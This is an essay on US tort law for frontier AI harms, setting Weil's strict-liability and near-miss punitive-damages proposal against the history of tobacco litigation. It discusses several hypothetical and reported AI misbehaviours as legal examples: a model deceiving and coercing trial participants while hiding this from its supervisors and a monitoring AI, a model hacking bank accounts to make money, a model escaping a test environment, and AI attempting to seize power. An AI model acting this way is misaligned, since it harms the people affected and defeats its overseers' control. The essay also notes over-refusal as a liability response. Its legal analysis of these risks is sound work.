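# Tort Liability for Frontier AI Harms and the Lessons of Tobacco Litigation

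## How tort law works and what it asks of AI developers

A tort is a civil wrong, other than a breach of contract, for which the injured person can sue. Tort law covers car crashes, botched operations and exploding bottles, and it applies to new technologies even before legislatures pass statutes about them. In the United States, it is mostly state law, which judges have built up case by case. The Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law* (2023) lists three purposes for it: compensating injured people, deterring conduct that injures them, and punishing wrongdoers.

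People worried about advanced AI have turned to tort law because it aims to deter harm. A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, develop the most capable general-purpose systems, known as frontier AI, and the US regulates that work only lightly. The question is whether the prospect of being sued can make these companies careful enough. The law professor Gabriel Weil would rely on it heavily, by combining strict liability with punitive damages for near misses, while others expect less of it. Tobacco provides the longest record of lawsuits against a rich industry with a dangerous product. What can we learn from it about how long tort law takes, how plaintiffs prove causation, and who pays when the harm exceeds the defendant's assets?

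### What a plaintiff must prove

Most claims against an AI developer will allege negligence, a failure to take reasonable care. If a driver looks at a phone and hits a cyclist, for example, the cyclist must prove that the driver owed a duty of reasonable care, that the driver breached it, that the cyclist suffered a harm courts recognise, and that the breach caused the harm. To prove causation, the cyclist must show that the accident would not have happened but for the breach, and that the link between the two is close enough for a court to think it fair to hold the driver responsible. The second part usually depends on whether a reasonable person could have foreseen this sort of injury.

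Duty is seldom in dispute when careless conduct injures people or damages property. Everyone owes a duty of reasonable care to anyone they foreseeably endanger, even without a contract, so AI developers already face considerable liability, as *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) points out. Breach is harder to establish, because nobody has yet settled what reasonable care means in training or releasing a model. Courts look to precedent, expert opinion, statutes and industry custom. Ignoring safety practices that competitors follow is strong evidence of negligence, while complying with every regulation helps a developer's defense but doesn't guarantee that it will win.

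The best-known attempt to make reasonable care exact comes from Judge Learned Hand, in the 1947 case *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* On his test a defendant breaches the duty of care by omitting a precaution for which

B < P × L

where B is the burden, or cost, of the precaution, P the probability of injury and L the size of the loss. Few precautions remove a risk altogether, so P has to mean the amount by which the precaution would have lowered the probability, as Weil notes in *Efficiency, Fairness, and the Externalization of Reasonable Risks*.

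Suppose a company is testing a model whose escape would cause $200 million in damage, and the chance of an escape is 3%. Better containment would cost $1 million and cut the chance to 1%. Here P × L is 2% of $200 million, or $4 million, so a company that skips the upgrade is negligent. A further upgrade would cost $3 million and cut the chance from 1% to 0.5%. It would prevent only $1 million of expected harm, so the company may reasonably decline it. A company that buys only the first upgrade still runs a 1% risk of a $200 million accident, an expected loss of $2 million. If the accident happens, the company owes nothing, and the victims bear the whole $200 million.

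Weil regards this as the formula's main defect. Drivers do not pay for accidents that happen despite careful driving, so they have no financial reason to consider those accidents when deciding whether to make a trip or how heavy a vehicle to drive. Courts hardly ever ask whether the trip was worth making. By the same reasoning, a developer that takes every standard precaution pays nothing for the remaining risk, so it has too little reason to build fewer or less dangerous models.

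The Yale law professor Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), thinks the gap is smaller than that for AI. A court can treat the decision to release a model as the careless act. In *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), for example, Pennsylvania's highest court held that a drug company breaches its duty by selling a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. Juries also don't work from an equation. California's standard instruction tells them to decide how a reasonably careful person would have acted. This is a fair answer for reckless releases, but a weaker one for a release that a jury would find reasonable on balance, where the remaining risk still falls on the victims.

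### Strict liability and product liability

Strict liability makes defendants liable for harm they cause even if they took reasonable care. Under this rule, the company in the containment example would bear the $2 million expected loss. US courts impose strict liability on abnormally dangerous activities such as blasting, which are uncommon and remain highly risky even when done with care. Van der Merwe and colleagues think frontier AI development could conceivably qualify, since only a few firms do it and the risks may prove unusually large. But they note that courts rarely add to the list and typically refuse to apply the rule to manufacturers once a dangerous object has left their possession. Ramakrishnan thinks qualifying will get harder over time, because he expects models with dangerous capabilities to spread to many developers. Under the current Restatement, an influential summary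 of the common law by the American Law Institute, an activity in common usage cannot count as abnormally dangerous.

Product liability lets a person injured by a defective product sue its commercial seller without proving that the seller was careless. It mixes strict liability with something closer to negligence, and the mix varies by state, though lawyers often describe it simply as strict. Under one common test, a design is defective if its risks outweigh its benefits. This is close to negligence, though California makes the defendant prove that the benefits outweigh the risks. Under another test, a design is defective if the product is less safe than consumers would expect.

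Courts have not settled whether software is a "product". They have mostly said it is not unless it came inside a physical object, but some recent decisions have treated other software as a product, including a trial court's ruling on a chatbot. Abraham and Sharkey, in *Untangling AI Liability* (2026), doubt that any single category can cover all AI harms, and would assign different harms to negligence, product liability, strict liability or new legislation.

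### Causation, misuse and money

When a product causes harm indirectly, or harms only some of the people exposed to it, a plaintiff has to prove both general causation, meaning that the product can cause this kind of harm, and specific causation, meaning that it caused the plaintiff's own harm. A smoker with lung cancer has to show that cigarettes cause lung cancer and that cigarettes, rather than something else, caused this tumour. With AI, the general question might be whether a model can help an unskilled person write working malware, and the specific question might be whether the person who attacked a particular hospital used that model and needed its help.

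A negligence plaintiff must also show that the careless part of the defendant's conduct caused the harm. If a company skipped a round of safety testing, the plaintiff has to show that the testing would have revealed the flaw and that the company would then have fixed or withheld the model. That is hard to show for systems whose inner workings are largely opaque. Ramakrishnan argues, however, that courts often relax the requirement when the evidence of breach is strong. In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), a federal appeals court allowed an inference of causation where the negligent act had raised the chance of exactly the type of accident that followed. Courts also loosened the ordinary causation rules for asbestos victims.

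However, the companies hold much of the evidence. In *Catastrophic Liability*, Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) argue that many AI labs disclose too little about their safety measures and testing for others to establish liability easily when harm occurs. Fear of lawsuits may make this worse, because if a company investigates and records a risk, a future plaintiff could use that record as evidence against it.

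When a third party deliberately causes harm, the defendant can argue that this misuse is an intervening cause, which breaks the causal chain between the defendant's breach and the harm. Courts now tend to accept this argument only if the misuse was unforeseeable. But they interpret "foreseeable" quite flexibly, and sometimes use it to block suits they consider unfair or undesirable for other reasons.

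A plaintiff who proves all this receives compensatory damages, which are meant to make up for the harm. Someone with $3,000 of property damage would receive $3,000, and possibly more for pain and suffering. A plaintiff can also receive punitive damages, which are meant to punish or deter, but only if the defendant's conduct was outrageous, which includes reckless indifference to the rights of others. Statutes and the Constitution can limit punitive damages.

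A defendant is judgment-proof when the damages it could owe exceed its assets and insurance. Beyond that point, larger harms cost it nothing more. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a developer, worth less than $1 trillion, that can release a model in two ways. One carries a 1% risk of $1 trillion in damage, and the other earns more but carries a 1% risk of $5 trillion. Under strict liability, the company would lose everything it owns in either disaster, so it has no financial reason to prefer the safer release. He concludes that negligence gives a better incentive here, because extra care gives the company a chance of owing nothing. That advantage depends on the company expecting a jury to recognise the extra care, even after a disaster on that scale. Some harms are uninsurable under any rule, because no defendant or insurer could pay for them or because no court would be left to order payment.

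### An escaped worm, a thieving model and a malware writer

Van der Merwe and colleagues applied the doctrine to three hypothetical accidents and in each case judged it plausible that the developer would be liable under existing law, though they said much was unclear. The American Law Institute has since started a project on the subject, with Ramakrishnan and Mark Geistfeld of New York University as reporters, according to The ALI Adviser's *Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence*.

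In one scenario, researchers testing a new model's capabilities prompt it to write a sophisticated computer worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine. The worm escapes through a flaw in the company's containment and damages millions of computers. Their owners have a fairly conventional negligence claim, because they can point to property damage, a foreseeable danger and a specific lapse in containment. If investigators trace the code to the company, the causal chain is short. Product liability does not apply, because the company sold nothing. This is probably the best scenario for a claim of strict liability for an abnormally dangerous activity, since the worm escaped from the company's own custody, but courts are reluctant to extend that category.

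How much the owners could recover is uncertain. An owner whose files survived but who paid experts to check the system may get nothing, because current tort law, as Ramakrishnan reads it, offers no remedy for an intrusion that does no tangible harm. Judges also sometimes cut off liability that they consider enormous or indeterminate, and claims over millions of machines could seem both. An escape of this kind happened in July 2026, when an OpenAI model broke out of a contained test environment and hacked into another company's online database.

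In another case, a user tells a released model to make money, and the model hacks into bank accounts, which neither the user nor the developer intended or predicted. The developer would gain little by arguing that nobody could have prevented this. Ramakrishnan thinks a company that used this defense for a dangerous release would risk punitive damages, and a California statute bars defendants from escaping liability by claiming that the AI acted autonomously.

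The account holders would have trouble establishing a duty of care because they have lost only money, and as a rule nobody owes strangers a duty to avoid causing them purely economic loss. In *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931), a lender lost money relying on an audit report that accountants had prepared carelessly, and New York's highest court refused to make the accountants pay. Ramakrishnan was one of the three who called liability plausible in 2024. He now warns that this rule might complicate recovery of money stolen from a bank account, and says outright that existing negligence doctrine gives someone defrauded by a model no claim against the developer. Product liability would seem to have the same problem, since it covers harm to persons and property. To hold the developer liable in the way employers are liable for torts their employees commit on the job, courts would have to treat a model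 as capable of committing a tort.

Ramakrishnan wants courts to recognise a new duty to take care not to release AI agents that do what would be a crime or an intentional tort if a human did it. He finds some support in *Moore Charitable Foundation v. PJT Partners* (2023), in which New York's highest court allowed a claim against an investment bank over an employee's fraud on an outsider. The bank knew or should have known that the employee was a special risk. The analogy is useful, but the case concerned a human employee, and the account holders would still need a judge willing to extend it to software.

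In the remaining case, a company releases a model without carefully evaluating how people might misuse it or fitting reasonably effective safeguards, and a user builds a worm with it that does millions of dollars of damage. The harm is property damage, and a large developer could pay for it. The dispute would be over whether the user's crime relieves the company of liability. AI companies and researchers have publicly warned of this kind of misuse, which makes it hard to call unforeseeable, and van der Merwe and colleagues expect that many courts would let a jury decide whether the safeguards were adequate. Other courts might not, as some have shielded gun makers from liability for foreseeable shootings, partly because they thought such liability would be bad for society. Outcomes in those gun cases depend heavily on the state. A product claim could be even harder to win. In *Gaines-Tabb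 v. ICI Explosives* (1998), a federal appeals court dismissed a claim against a fertiliser maker whose product had been turned into a weapon, because the plaintiff could not show that the fertiliser was less safe than a farmer would expect.

Causation is easy to prove in the hypothetical malware case only because the attacker is assumed to be unable to build the worm without the model, or with a properly safeguarded one. Real victims would have to prove that, and might never learn that AI was involved. A developer that runs the model on its own servers can log what users do, but if it publishes the model's weights (the numbers that make it up), anyone can run a copy that the developer can't monitor. Ramakrishnan points out that, perversely, the riskier way to release a model also leaves plaintiffs with less evidence. Under negligence, a jury can at least hold the choice of release method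 against the developer, but he finds no such counterweight under strict liability.

Tobacco is the usual comparison because cigarette makers also sold a lawful and profitable product, knew more about its dangers than their customers did, and could dispute causation in each plaintiff's case. They faced potential damages large enough to raise doubts about their solvency. The litigation continued past the Master Settlement Agreement of 1998, long enough to show how courts and companies dealt with these problems.

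## The theory: strict liability and punitive damages for near misses

Weil proposed in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that AI developers should pay for all the risk they impose on others, including the risk of disasters whose damages would be too large for anyone to pay. A revised version, *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*, is due to appear in the Oregon Law Review in 2027.

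The argument starts from the idea of an externality, a cost that falls on people outside a transaction. In AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), a podcast interview, Weil imagined a model with a 50% chance of making its developer $100 billion and a one-in-a-million chance of destroying the world. He considers this a good bet for the developer but a bad one for the world. Governments often tax externalities, but Weil, who used to advocate a carbon tax, doubts that a tax would work for AI. Every tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage, whereas two models of the same size can differ greatly in how dangerous they are, and nobody can reliably measure this before release. When AI injures someone, though, the harm will usually come from a particular developer's system, so the victim has somebody to sue.

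The next step is strict liability. Weil points out in *Your AI Breaks It?* that if a neighbour's pet tiger bites off your hand, the neighbour owes you compensation however careful they were. He would also treat training and deploying advanced AI systems with unpredictable capabilities as abnormally dangerous. Developers would then pay for accidents that happen despite reasonable care, as long as they could afford to.

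No court can collect full damages after an uninsurable catastrophe, so Weil would have juries award punitive damages for the risk of one when a near miss comes to trial. A near miss is a harm small enough to compensate that shows a much larger one could have happened. The award would depend on how much uninsurable risk the developer took and how far preventing this particular harm would also have reduced that risk. Stopping a model from deceiving people would probably make a catastrophe less likely, but correcting its arithmetic on invoices probably wouldn't, so a suit over invoice errors should bring little or nothing in punitive damages.

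Finally, developers would have to carry liability insurance, and the required cover would rise with a model's dangerous capabilities. The threat of damages may not worry executives who don't believe that AI could cause a catastrophe. An insurer with its own money at stake is likely to be more cautious, and its premiums would make the developer pay for the risk as soon as it deployed the model.

### A clinical trial and the Constitution

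Weil's main example, worked out numerically in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024), is an AI system that runs a clinical trial of a risky new drug. It can't recruit enough people honestly, so it deceives or coerces people into taking part and hides this from its human supervisors and a weaker AI system that monitors it. The drug makes the participants very ill, and they sue. The developer probably could not have been confident beforehand that any failure would be this limited.

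Suppose 100 participants each suffered $100,000 of harm, which makes $10 million in compensatory damages. The jury also finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2% risk of an uninsurable catastrophe, with average harm of $1 trillion. The expected harm is

0.002 × $1 trillion = $2 billion

so each participant would receive $20 million in punitive damages on top of the $100,000. The ratio of punitive to compensatory damages is 200 to 1.

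In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the US Supreme Court struck down a $145 million punitive award against an insurance company in a case with $1 million in compensatory damages. The Court said that few awards above a single-digit ratio of punitive to compensatory damages would satisfy the Constitution's guarantee of due process. At 9 to 1, the participants in the drug trial would share $90 million in punitive damages, less than a twentieth of what Weil's theory requires.

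The ratio is not an absolute limit. In *TXO v. Alliance Resources* (1993), the Court upheld $10 million in punitive damages on $19,000 of actual harm, partly because the defendant's scheme could have done much more damage if it had succeeded. Weil's reasoning about near misses is similar.

A tobacco case, *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007), may be the bigger obstacle. Jesse Williams, a heavy smoker from Oregon, died of lung cancer, and his widow sued Philip Morris for deceiving him about the danger. Her lawyer asked the jury to think of all the other smokers in the state, and it awarded $821,000 in compensatory damages and $79.5 million in punitive damages. The Supreme Court held that a jury may not punish a defendant for harming people outside the suit, partly because the defendant has no chance to contest their claims. Jurors may consider harm to others when judging how reprehensible the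 conduct was, but when a court compares the award with the harm that could have happened, only potential harm to the plaintiff counts. Almost all of Weil's $1 trillion would fall on people who never took part in the drug trial. His supporters could argue that the award charges the developer for a risk it took rather than punishing it for injuring strangers, but a court would have to accept that distinction.

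Legislatures could remove most of the other obstacles. Punitive damages currently require malice or recklessness, which plaintiffs could seldom prove in AI cases. Polinsky and Shavell argued long ago that such damages should instead make up for the cases in which a wrongdoer escapes paying. Courts never adopted the idea, and Weil told AXRP that he doesn't expect them to follow him either. A state could drop the malice or recklessness requirement by statute. It could also make frontier AI development subject to strict liability, require insurance, and change wrongful death law, which in almost every state doesn't compensate for the value of a life to the person who lost it and, read literally, would award no damages for a quick and painless human extinction.

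A statute cannot override due process, but Weil thinks legislation would help because it would warn companies of what they might owe, and fair notice is one of the Court's concerns. Such notice could plausibly help against objections based on the ratio of punitive to compensatory damages. It seems less likely to satisfy *Williams*, which bars punishing a defendant for harm to people who are not parties to the suit, because advance notice would not make them parties.

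### Why near misses must be common

The amount a developer can pay also limits how large a catastrophe these damages can cover. Weil told AXRP that liability policies tend to cover at most about $10 billion. Suppose a developer can pay only that much after each near miss. If there are 1,000 near misses for every catastrophe, the payments can cover a catastrophe of $10 trillion. If there are only 10, they can cover $100 billion, and the developer has no financial reason to worry about any harm beyond that.

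In the drug trial, a $2 billion award makes the developer pay for the whole risk only if the deployment was certain to lead to such a lawsuit. If the chance of a lawsuit was one in ten, the developer could have expected to pay $200 million for a $2 billion risk. To correct for this, the jury would have to award $20 billion, which is twice the available cover.

Weil points out that near misses need not be numerous, or even happen, if companies expect to pay for them and take care to avoid them. But near misses still have to be much more likely than catastrophes. Daniel Filan, who interviewed him, worried that a very capable system might either behave well or do something terrible and get away with it. Weil replied that some systems might try to seize power and fail, and others might have goals so narrow or short-term that they wouldn't mind getting caught. The OpenAI model that broke out of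 its test environment in July 2026 suggests that at least some alarming failures come to light early. Nobody knows how often this would happen with more capable systems, and Weil accepts in *The limits of liability* (2024) that his mechanism would not work for risks that give no warning.

Companies might also learn to prevent the small harms that lead to lawsuits without making a catastrophe any less likely. In a discussion of *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, an online summary of his paper, Weil replied that the damages should therefore depend heavily on how strongly the risk of small harms is correlated with the risk of catastrophe. Juries would then have to estimate that correlation as well as the risk of catastrophe.

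### Can a jury price a catastrophe that didn't happen?

Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, expects such estimates to be improvised and to vary widely. In the drug trial, if the jury believed an expert who put the risk of catastrophe at 0.002% instead of 0.2%, the punitive damages would fall from $2 billion to $20 million. Trout also thinks developers would get only a vague idea of what to fix from the awards, and might find good lawyers a safer investment than safety research.

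Weil replies that any policy on AI risk depends on some estimate of its size, and that a regulator has to make that estimate earlier, whereas a jury has seen how the system failed. He also thinks juries can be inaccurate as long as their estimates aren't consistently too high or too low, because companies respond to the damages they expect to pay on average.

The reply about averages works less well for a company that can't pay the largest awards. Suppose the right award is $8 billion, and juries are equally likely to choose $2 billion or $14 billion. A company that can pay only $10 billion will pay $6 billion on average, which is too little even though the juries are unbiased. A fixed formula would reduce the variation. The economist Robin Hanson suggested a formula that increases damages with each item a failure matches on a checklist of ways AI could kill everyone. Weil finds that formula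 arbitrary, though he would welcome a better one.

### Lost benefits and the "abnormally dangerous" label

Ramakrishnan instead objects that strict liability makes developers pay for all the harm their models do, while they collect only part of the benefit. He imagines a model that teaches coding so well that a novice learns enough to break into a crypto wallet. Under a general rule of strict liability, the developer would have to compensate the victim simply for having taught the thief. The developer would also be liable whenever somebody asked the model for the safe dose of a common medicine and used the answer for self-harm, so it might train the model to refuse far too often.

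Weil would have the government subsidise the benefits directly, through grants, tax credits or prizes, and still make developers pay for the harm. Ramakrishnan replies that a general subsidy wouldn't change the developer's decision about the medicine question, because the developer would receive the money either way and refusing to answer would still reduce its liability. Only a subsidy tied to particular kinds of answers would help, and he doubts that any legislature would write one. His argument seems the stronger one for everyday uses of AI.

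It has less force against a rule that covers only the most dangerous capabilities, such as designing new pathogens. Ramakrishnan objects that the boundary of such a rule is hard to draw. A model that can attack critical infrastructure by itself might count as abnormally dangerous, but it is less clear whether one that finds flaws in sophisticated code, or in simple code, would too. He thinks these abilities differ only in how much risk they create, which negligence already takes into account. He adds that publishing a model with hacking skills may sometimes help defenders more than attackers, yet a strictly liable developer would still have to pay for the attacks.

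Weil concedes that courts are unlikely to apply the label on their own, but he thinks it fits the existing test and would be a modest extension. He also considers strict liability easier to administer, since a court wouldn't have to decide what reasonable care means in such a technical field. A legislature could set the boundary by statute. California and New York have already defined catastrophic AI harm in their safety statutes, so drafting a definition looks manageable.

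### Companies that cannot pay

Ramakrishnan's bankruptcy argument is harder to answer: under strict liability, a 1% risk of $5 trillion in damage costs a company no more than a 1% risk of $1 trillion if either would ruin it. He also describes a developer with $5 billion in assets that could cause $200 billion of harm. It can choose one of three safety programmes, and the last two columns follow from his figures:

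| Programme | Cost | Remaining risk | Expected harm to others | Developer's expected loss if liable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $2 billion | $50 million |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $1 billion | $25 million |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $200 million | $5 million |

Under strict liability, the developer would choose the basic programme, which would cost it $60 million including the expected loss, compared with $75 million for the advanced programme and $205 million for the comprehensive one. Under negligence, if juries accepted the advanced programme as reasonable care, the developer would choose that programme because it could spend $50 million and owe nothing.

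But Learned Hand's formula requires the comprehensive programme, because the last $150 million of spending prevents $800 million of expected harm. If juries required it too, the developer would have to spend $200 million to escape liability. It would save money by choosing the basic programme and risking bankruptcy, just as it would under strict liability. On these figures, negligence improves on strict liability only if juries require less care than the formula does.

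Ramakrishnan's examples also leave out Weil's punitive damages. The two releases carry a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion and $5 trillion in harm, so their expected harms are $10 billion and $50 billion. If each release were certain to produce a near miss first, juries could award those amounts in punitive damages, and the company would save $40 billion by choosing the safer release. If near misses were no more likely than the catastrophe, the awards would have to be $1 trillion and $5 trillion, and the company would again go bankrupt either way.

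Compulsory insurance doesn't solve this if the policy has a fixed limit. An insurer that will pay at most $10 billion loses the same amount in both disasters, so it has no reason to charge more for the riskier release. If the required cover rises with the possible harm, as Weil proposes, the company would need a $5 trillion policy. Nobody would sell it one, so the release could go ahead only if investors put up the money.

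### The nuclear alternative

Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, would rather model AI liability on the rules for nuclear power. Kierans and colleagues describe the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 as capping liability for radiological damage from an accident at the maximum insurance available to the industry. Plant operators must buy insurance. Trout would make frontier developers strictly liable for events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have. Victims could sue only the developer, which would have to carry insurance up to a cap well above what it could be expected to pay itself. He doubts that a cap much higher than $200 billion or so would make developers more careful, and thinks they would do less instead.

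He expects insurers to act partly as regulators. With little accident data, they would have to study the technology and inspect their customers, as nuclear insurers do with specialist engineers. The nuclear industry also inspects itself through the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. When one utility ignored its warnings, the institute took them to the utility's board and the federal regulator, and the top executives were fired as a result.

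For harms that insurance cannot cover, Trout proposes that the government charge developers a fee for each training run, based on computing power and estimated risk. The risk estimates would come from a regular survey of independent experts and developers. The survey would pay people more when their answers were more common than respondents had predicted, which rewards honesty if most other respondents are honest. The fees could help fund safety research. The nuclear scheme instead based its government fees on a plant's maximum power output, so running a plant more safely did not lower its fee.

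Such a fee doesn't depend on near misses, and it should avoid the problem in *Williams* because it is not a punishment. But somebody has to estimate the risk before any failure has provided evidence, and Trout says that the survey method needs more testing. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) warns that there could also be disputes over what counts as an "AI incident". Weil rejects the nuclear model because it leaves the public to bear the largest losses. He thinks this is tolerable for reactors, which governments know how to make safe, but not for AI.

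In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) now favours a narrow insurance mandate for catastrophic risks. The mandate would encourage a specialised insurer, ideally one that the developers own jointly, and would not let a developer insure itself through a subsidiary. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, so he has a commercial interest in the question, although the company did not fund the research.

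### Liability or regulation

In 2024 Ramakrishnan wrote a newspaper article titled "Tort Law Is the Best Way to Regulate AI", but he has since changed his mind because highly dangerous capabilities are now emerging. He wants the law to require developers to investigate and reduce their risks, and to give officials or independent experts the power to check that they do so before anyone is hurt. He worries that a developer facing a ruinous judgment has little left to lose, and may rush out a more dangerous model in the hope of earning enough to survive. Weil's punitive damages could put a company in this position after a fairly small accident.

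Weil doubts that regulators know enough to write good rules. They can require established safety practices, but nobody yet knows how to make arbitrarily capable AI safe, and he thinks the prospect of paying for the risk would push companies to find out. He accepts that liability leaves gaps. Election interference is unlikely to give anyone a legal claim, so it may need other policies, and some direct regulation may be warranted for models whose weights are published. He suggests treaties under which countries enforce each other's judgments, so that liability can reach foreign developers with few assets in the country where the harm occurs. He answers the objection that tort law develops too slowly by saying that legislatures should set the liability rules in advance.

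Weil's insurance requirement is a form of regulation, since it can block a release before any harm occurs, and he calls it a bit of a hybrid. He prefers to let insurers decide whether a release can go ahead because they lose money when they underestimate a risk. But their losses stop at the policy limit, so someone else would still have to decide how much coverage is enough for the largest disasters.

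## The historical record: time, proof and payment in tobacco litigation

In 1950, scientists published studies linking cigarettes to lung cancer. Forty-eight years later, the largest American cigarette makers agreed to pay most of the states for smokers' medical care. For the first four decades of that period, smokers who sued individually collected nothing. Most of the dates below come from Engstrom and Rabin's *Pursuing Public Health Through Litigation* (2021) and Lester and Cork's *A Complex Achievement*.

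| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1950 | Scientists publish studies linking smoking to lung cancer |
| March 1954 | Ira Lowe, a factory worker with lung cancer, files the first suit, and later drops it |
| 1964 | The US Surgeon General's report concludes that smoking causes lung cancer |
| 1965 | Congress requires warning labels on cigarette packs |
| 1983–1992 | *Cipollone v. Liggett Group* goes to trial and to the Supreme Court before the family gives up |
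| May 1994 | Mississippi sues the cigarette makers for its medical costs |
| 1996 | A Florida jury awards a former air-traffic controller $750,000, ending the industry's winning streak |
| July 1997 – May 1998 | Mississippi, Florida, Texas and Minnesota settle separately |
| November 1998 | The other 46 states sign the Master Settlement Agreement |

### Why smokers lost

Estimates of the number of suits before the mid-1990s run from about 300 to more than 800, but only about two dozen reached trial. The companies had decided early that a single loss would attract thousands of claimants, and a 1977 industry memo told lawyers to "refuse to settle any case for any amount". *A Sociolegal History of the Tobacco Tort Litigation* (Rabin, 1992) describes a strategy of wearing opponents down by making each case as expensive as possible.

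In Rose Cipollone's case, for example, company lawyers questioned her for four days, on matters as remote as whether she bit her fingernails. After a four-month trial, the jury awarded $400,000, but appeals followed and the case was heading for a second trial when the family dropped it. Cipollone had died by then, and her lawyers had spent more than $500,000 of their own money.

The companies also kept their documents hidden. They resisted discovery, the stage of a lawsuit when each side must hand over evidence, and persuaded judges to forbid plaintiffs' lawyers from sharing what they found. So each new lawyer, often working alone, had to gather the evidence again.

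Jurors blamed the smokers. The companies argued that smokers knew the risk and accepted it, while also denying that smoking had been shown to cause cancer. *Compromise or Capitulation*, an article on tobacco regulation, points out that warning labels strengthened the first argument. In 1992 the Supreme Court ruled in *Cipollone* that federal labelling law blocked most claims that the companies should have given better warnings, though smokers could still sue for fraud.

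A FindLaw commentary argues that tobacco plaintiffs lost not only because they faced a more powerful opponent, as is popularly believed, but also because their arguments stretched settled tort law. Other manufacturers fared much worse in the same courts. *The Second Wave of Tobacco Litigation* (Levin, 1987) noted that lawsuits had already bankrupted both the asbestos company Manville and A. H. Robins, which made the Dalkon Shield contraceptive. Engstrom and Rabin attribute the difference largely to how innocent the victims seem. On that view, a hospital attacked with AI-written malware should do better in court than a user who ignored a chatbot's warnings.

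### How the states got a settlement in four and a half years

Mississippi's attorney general, Mike Moore, sued the tobacco companies on 23 May 1994 to recover what the state had spent treating smokers under Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for poor people. Because the plaintiff was the state and not a smoker, the companies could not argue that it had accepted the risk of smoking. The state also hired experienced private lawyers, who would be paid only if they won. The political scientist Martha Derthick adds that many attorneys general could sue without the agreement of the rest of their state's government.

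The timing also helped the states. From 1993, whistleblowers released internal papers showing that the companies had manipulated nicotine levels and suppressed information about health risks. In 1995, judges in Mississippi and Minnesota refused to dismiss the states' claims, which allowed the cases to proceed to discovery. The Minnesota case alone made millions of pages of documents public, according to *Fighting Tobacco Smoking*, a review of tobacco control. By the summer of 1997, forty states had sued, and the industry's legal bills exceeded $600 million a year.

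A rival approach, the nationwide class action, failed in *Castano v. American Tobacco*. About sixty law firms put in $100,000 each to sue on behalf of some 90 million people addicted to nicotine, but a federal appeals court decertified the class in 1996 because state laws differed too much for one trial.

The states' litigation took four and a half years, but that figure understates how long tort law took to work. The states relied on decades of medical research and on secrets that took almost as long to come out. Their legal theory was also untested, and it stayed that way because the companies settled before any jury ruled on it.

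### Is tort law too slow for AI?

Van der Merwe and colleagues warn that a claim can take years or even decades to reach a final judgment. Courts can develop the law only when suitable cases reach them, and most viable claims settle before a court rules. A frontier model may be obsolete before a court decides whether its developer was negligent.

Weil replies that companies respond to the liability they expect, so a legislature can influence them immediately by announcing the rules. Van der Merwe and colleagues partly agree, since the threat of a long lawsuit can itself change behaviour.

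Cigarette makers did expect liability, though, and that did not make them careful. By the mid-1950s they could see that successful suits might ruin them. In January 1954 they had promised, in an advertisement in 448 newspapers, to cooperate with public health officials, but for decades afterwards they funded skewed research and fought every claim. Ramakrishnan similarly worries that the threat of being sued discourages AI developers from investigating and disclosing risks.

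Weil could answer that the cigarette makers expected to win, and that a strict liability statute would have changed that expectation. But the companies would still have had strong reason to dispute causation and hide evidence of it. Legislation can also help an industry. The warning-label law, an early statute about the dangers of smoking, ended up protecting the companies in court. Weil's reply is therefore strongest if the strict liability statute comes early, makes causation easier to prove, and requires companies to keep and disclose evidence.

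### Proving what made a smoker ill

Nobody can tell by looking at a tumour whether smoking caused it, so courts have to rely partly on statistics. The relative risk, or RR, is the rate of a disease among people exposed to something divided by the rate among people who were not. Suppose that 10 of every 100,000 non-smokers develop lung cancer in a year, compared with 100 of every 100,000 smokers. The relative risk is 10. About 10 of the 100 smokers would have fallen ill anyway, so smoking accounts for the other 90. In general, the share of cases among exposed people that the exposure accounts for is

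(RR − 1) / RR

which is 9/10, or 90%, when the relative risk is 10. A plaintiff in a civil case has to show that smoking more likely than not caused the illness. On this reasoning, any relative risk above 2 is enough, because it gives a probability above 50%.

The formula gives only an average. A heavy smoker's probability is higher, and a smoker who also worked with asbestos is harder to assess. The studies have to compare similar groups of people, and the formula can miss cancers that smoking made appear sooner than they otherwise would have. Still, the Surgeon General's 1964 report put an average male smoker's risk of lung cancer at nine to ten times a non-smoker's. Smokers with lung cancer therefore had strong evidence of specific causation thirty years before the states sued. They still had to pay doctors, pathologists and epidemiologists to present it, and then persuade jurors who thought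 smoking was the smoker's own choice.

For diseases with many other common causes, the statistics are less favourable. If the relative risk is 1.5, the formula gives 33%, and a smoker relying on it alone should lose. Suppose a state has spent $50,000 on each of 1,000 smokers with this disease. Smoking accounts for about 333 of the cases, so the state can recover about $16.7 million without showing which 333 they were, even though every individual claim would fail on these statistics alone.

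Florida and Massachusetts passed statutes to help them recover Medicaid costs from tobacco companies (Hering 2018, *Tobacco*). Florida's 1994 statute let the state prove causation with statistics and barred the companies from arguing that smokers had accepted the risk. Levy (1997), in *Tobacco Medicaid Litigation*, complained that the statute stripped the companies of their traditional rights. Florida's supreme court upheld most of it in 1996 but required the state to identify the patients so that the companies could contest the payments made for them.

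Some AI harms might suit this method. If thousands of people used the same chatbot, researchers could compare their rate of some psychiatric illness with that of similar people who did not use it. Victims of a single cyberattack would have no such rates to compare and would need direct evidence, such as the developer's logs.

### What the companies agreed to pay

The companies first sought protection from lawsuits through Congress. In June 1997 they and the states proposed a national settlement under which the industry would pay about $368 billion over 25 years. In return, the settlement would have ended class actions, ruled out punitive damages for past conduct, and capped the industry's payments on individual claims at $5 billion a year. Congress also considered a harsher bill without these protections, but passed neither.

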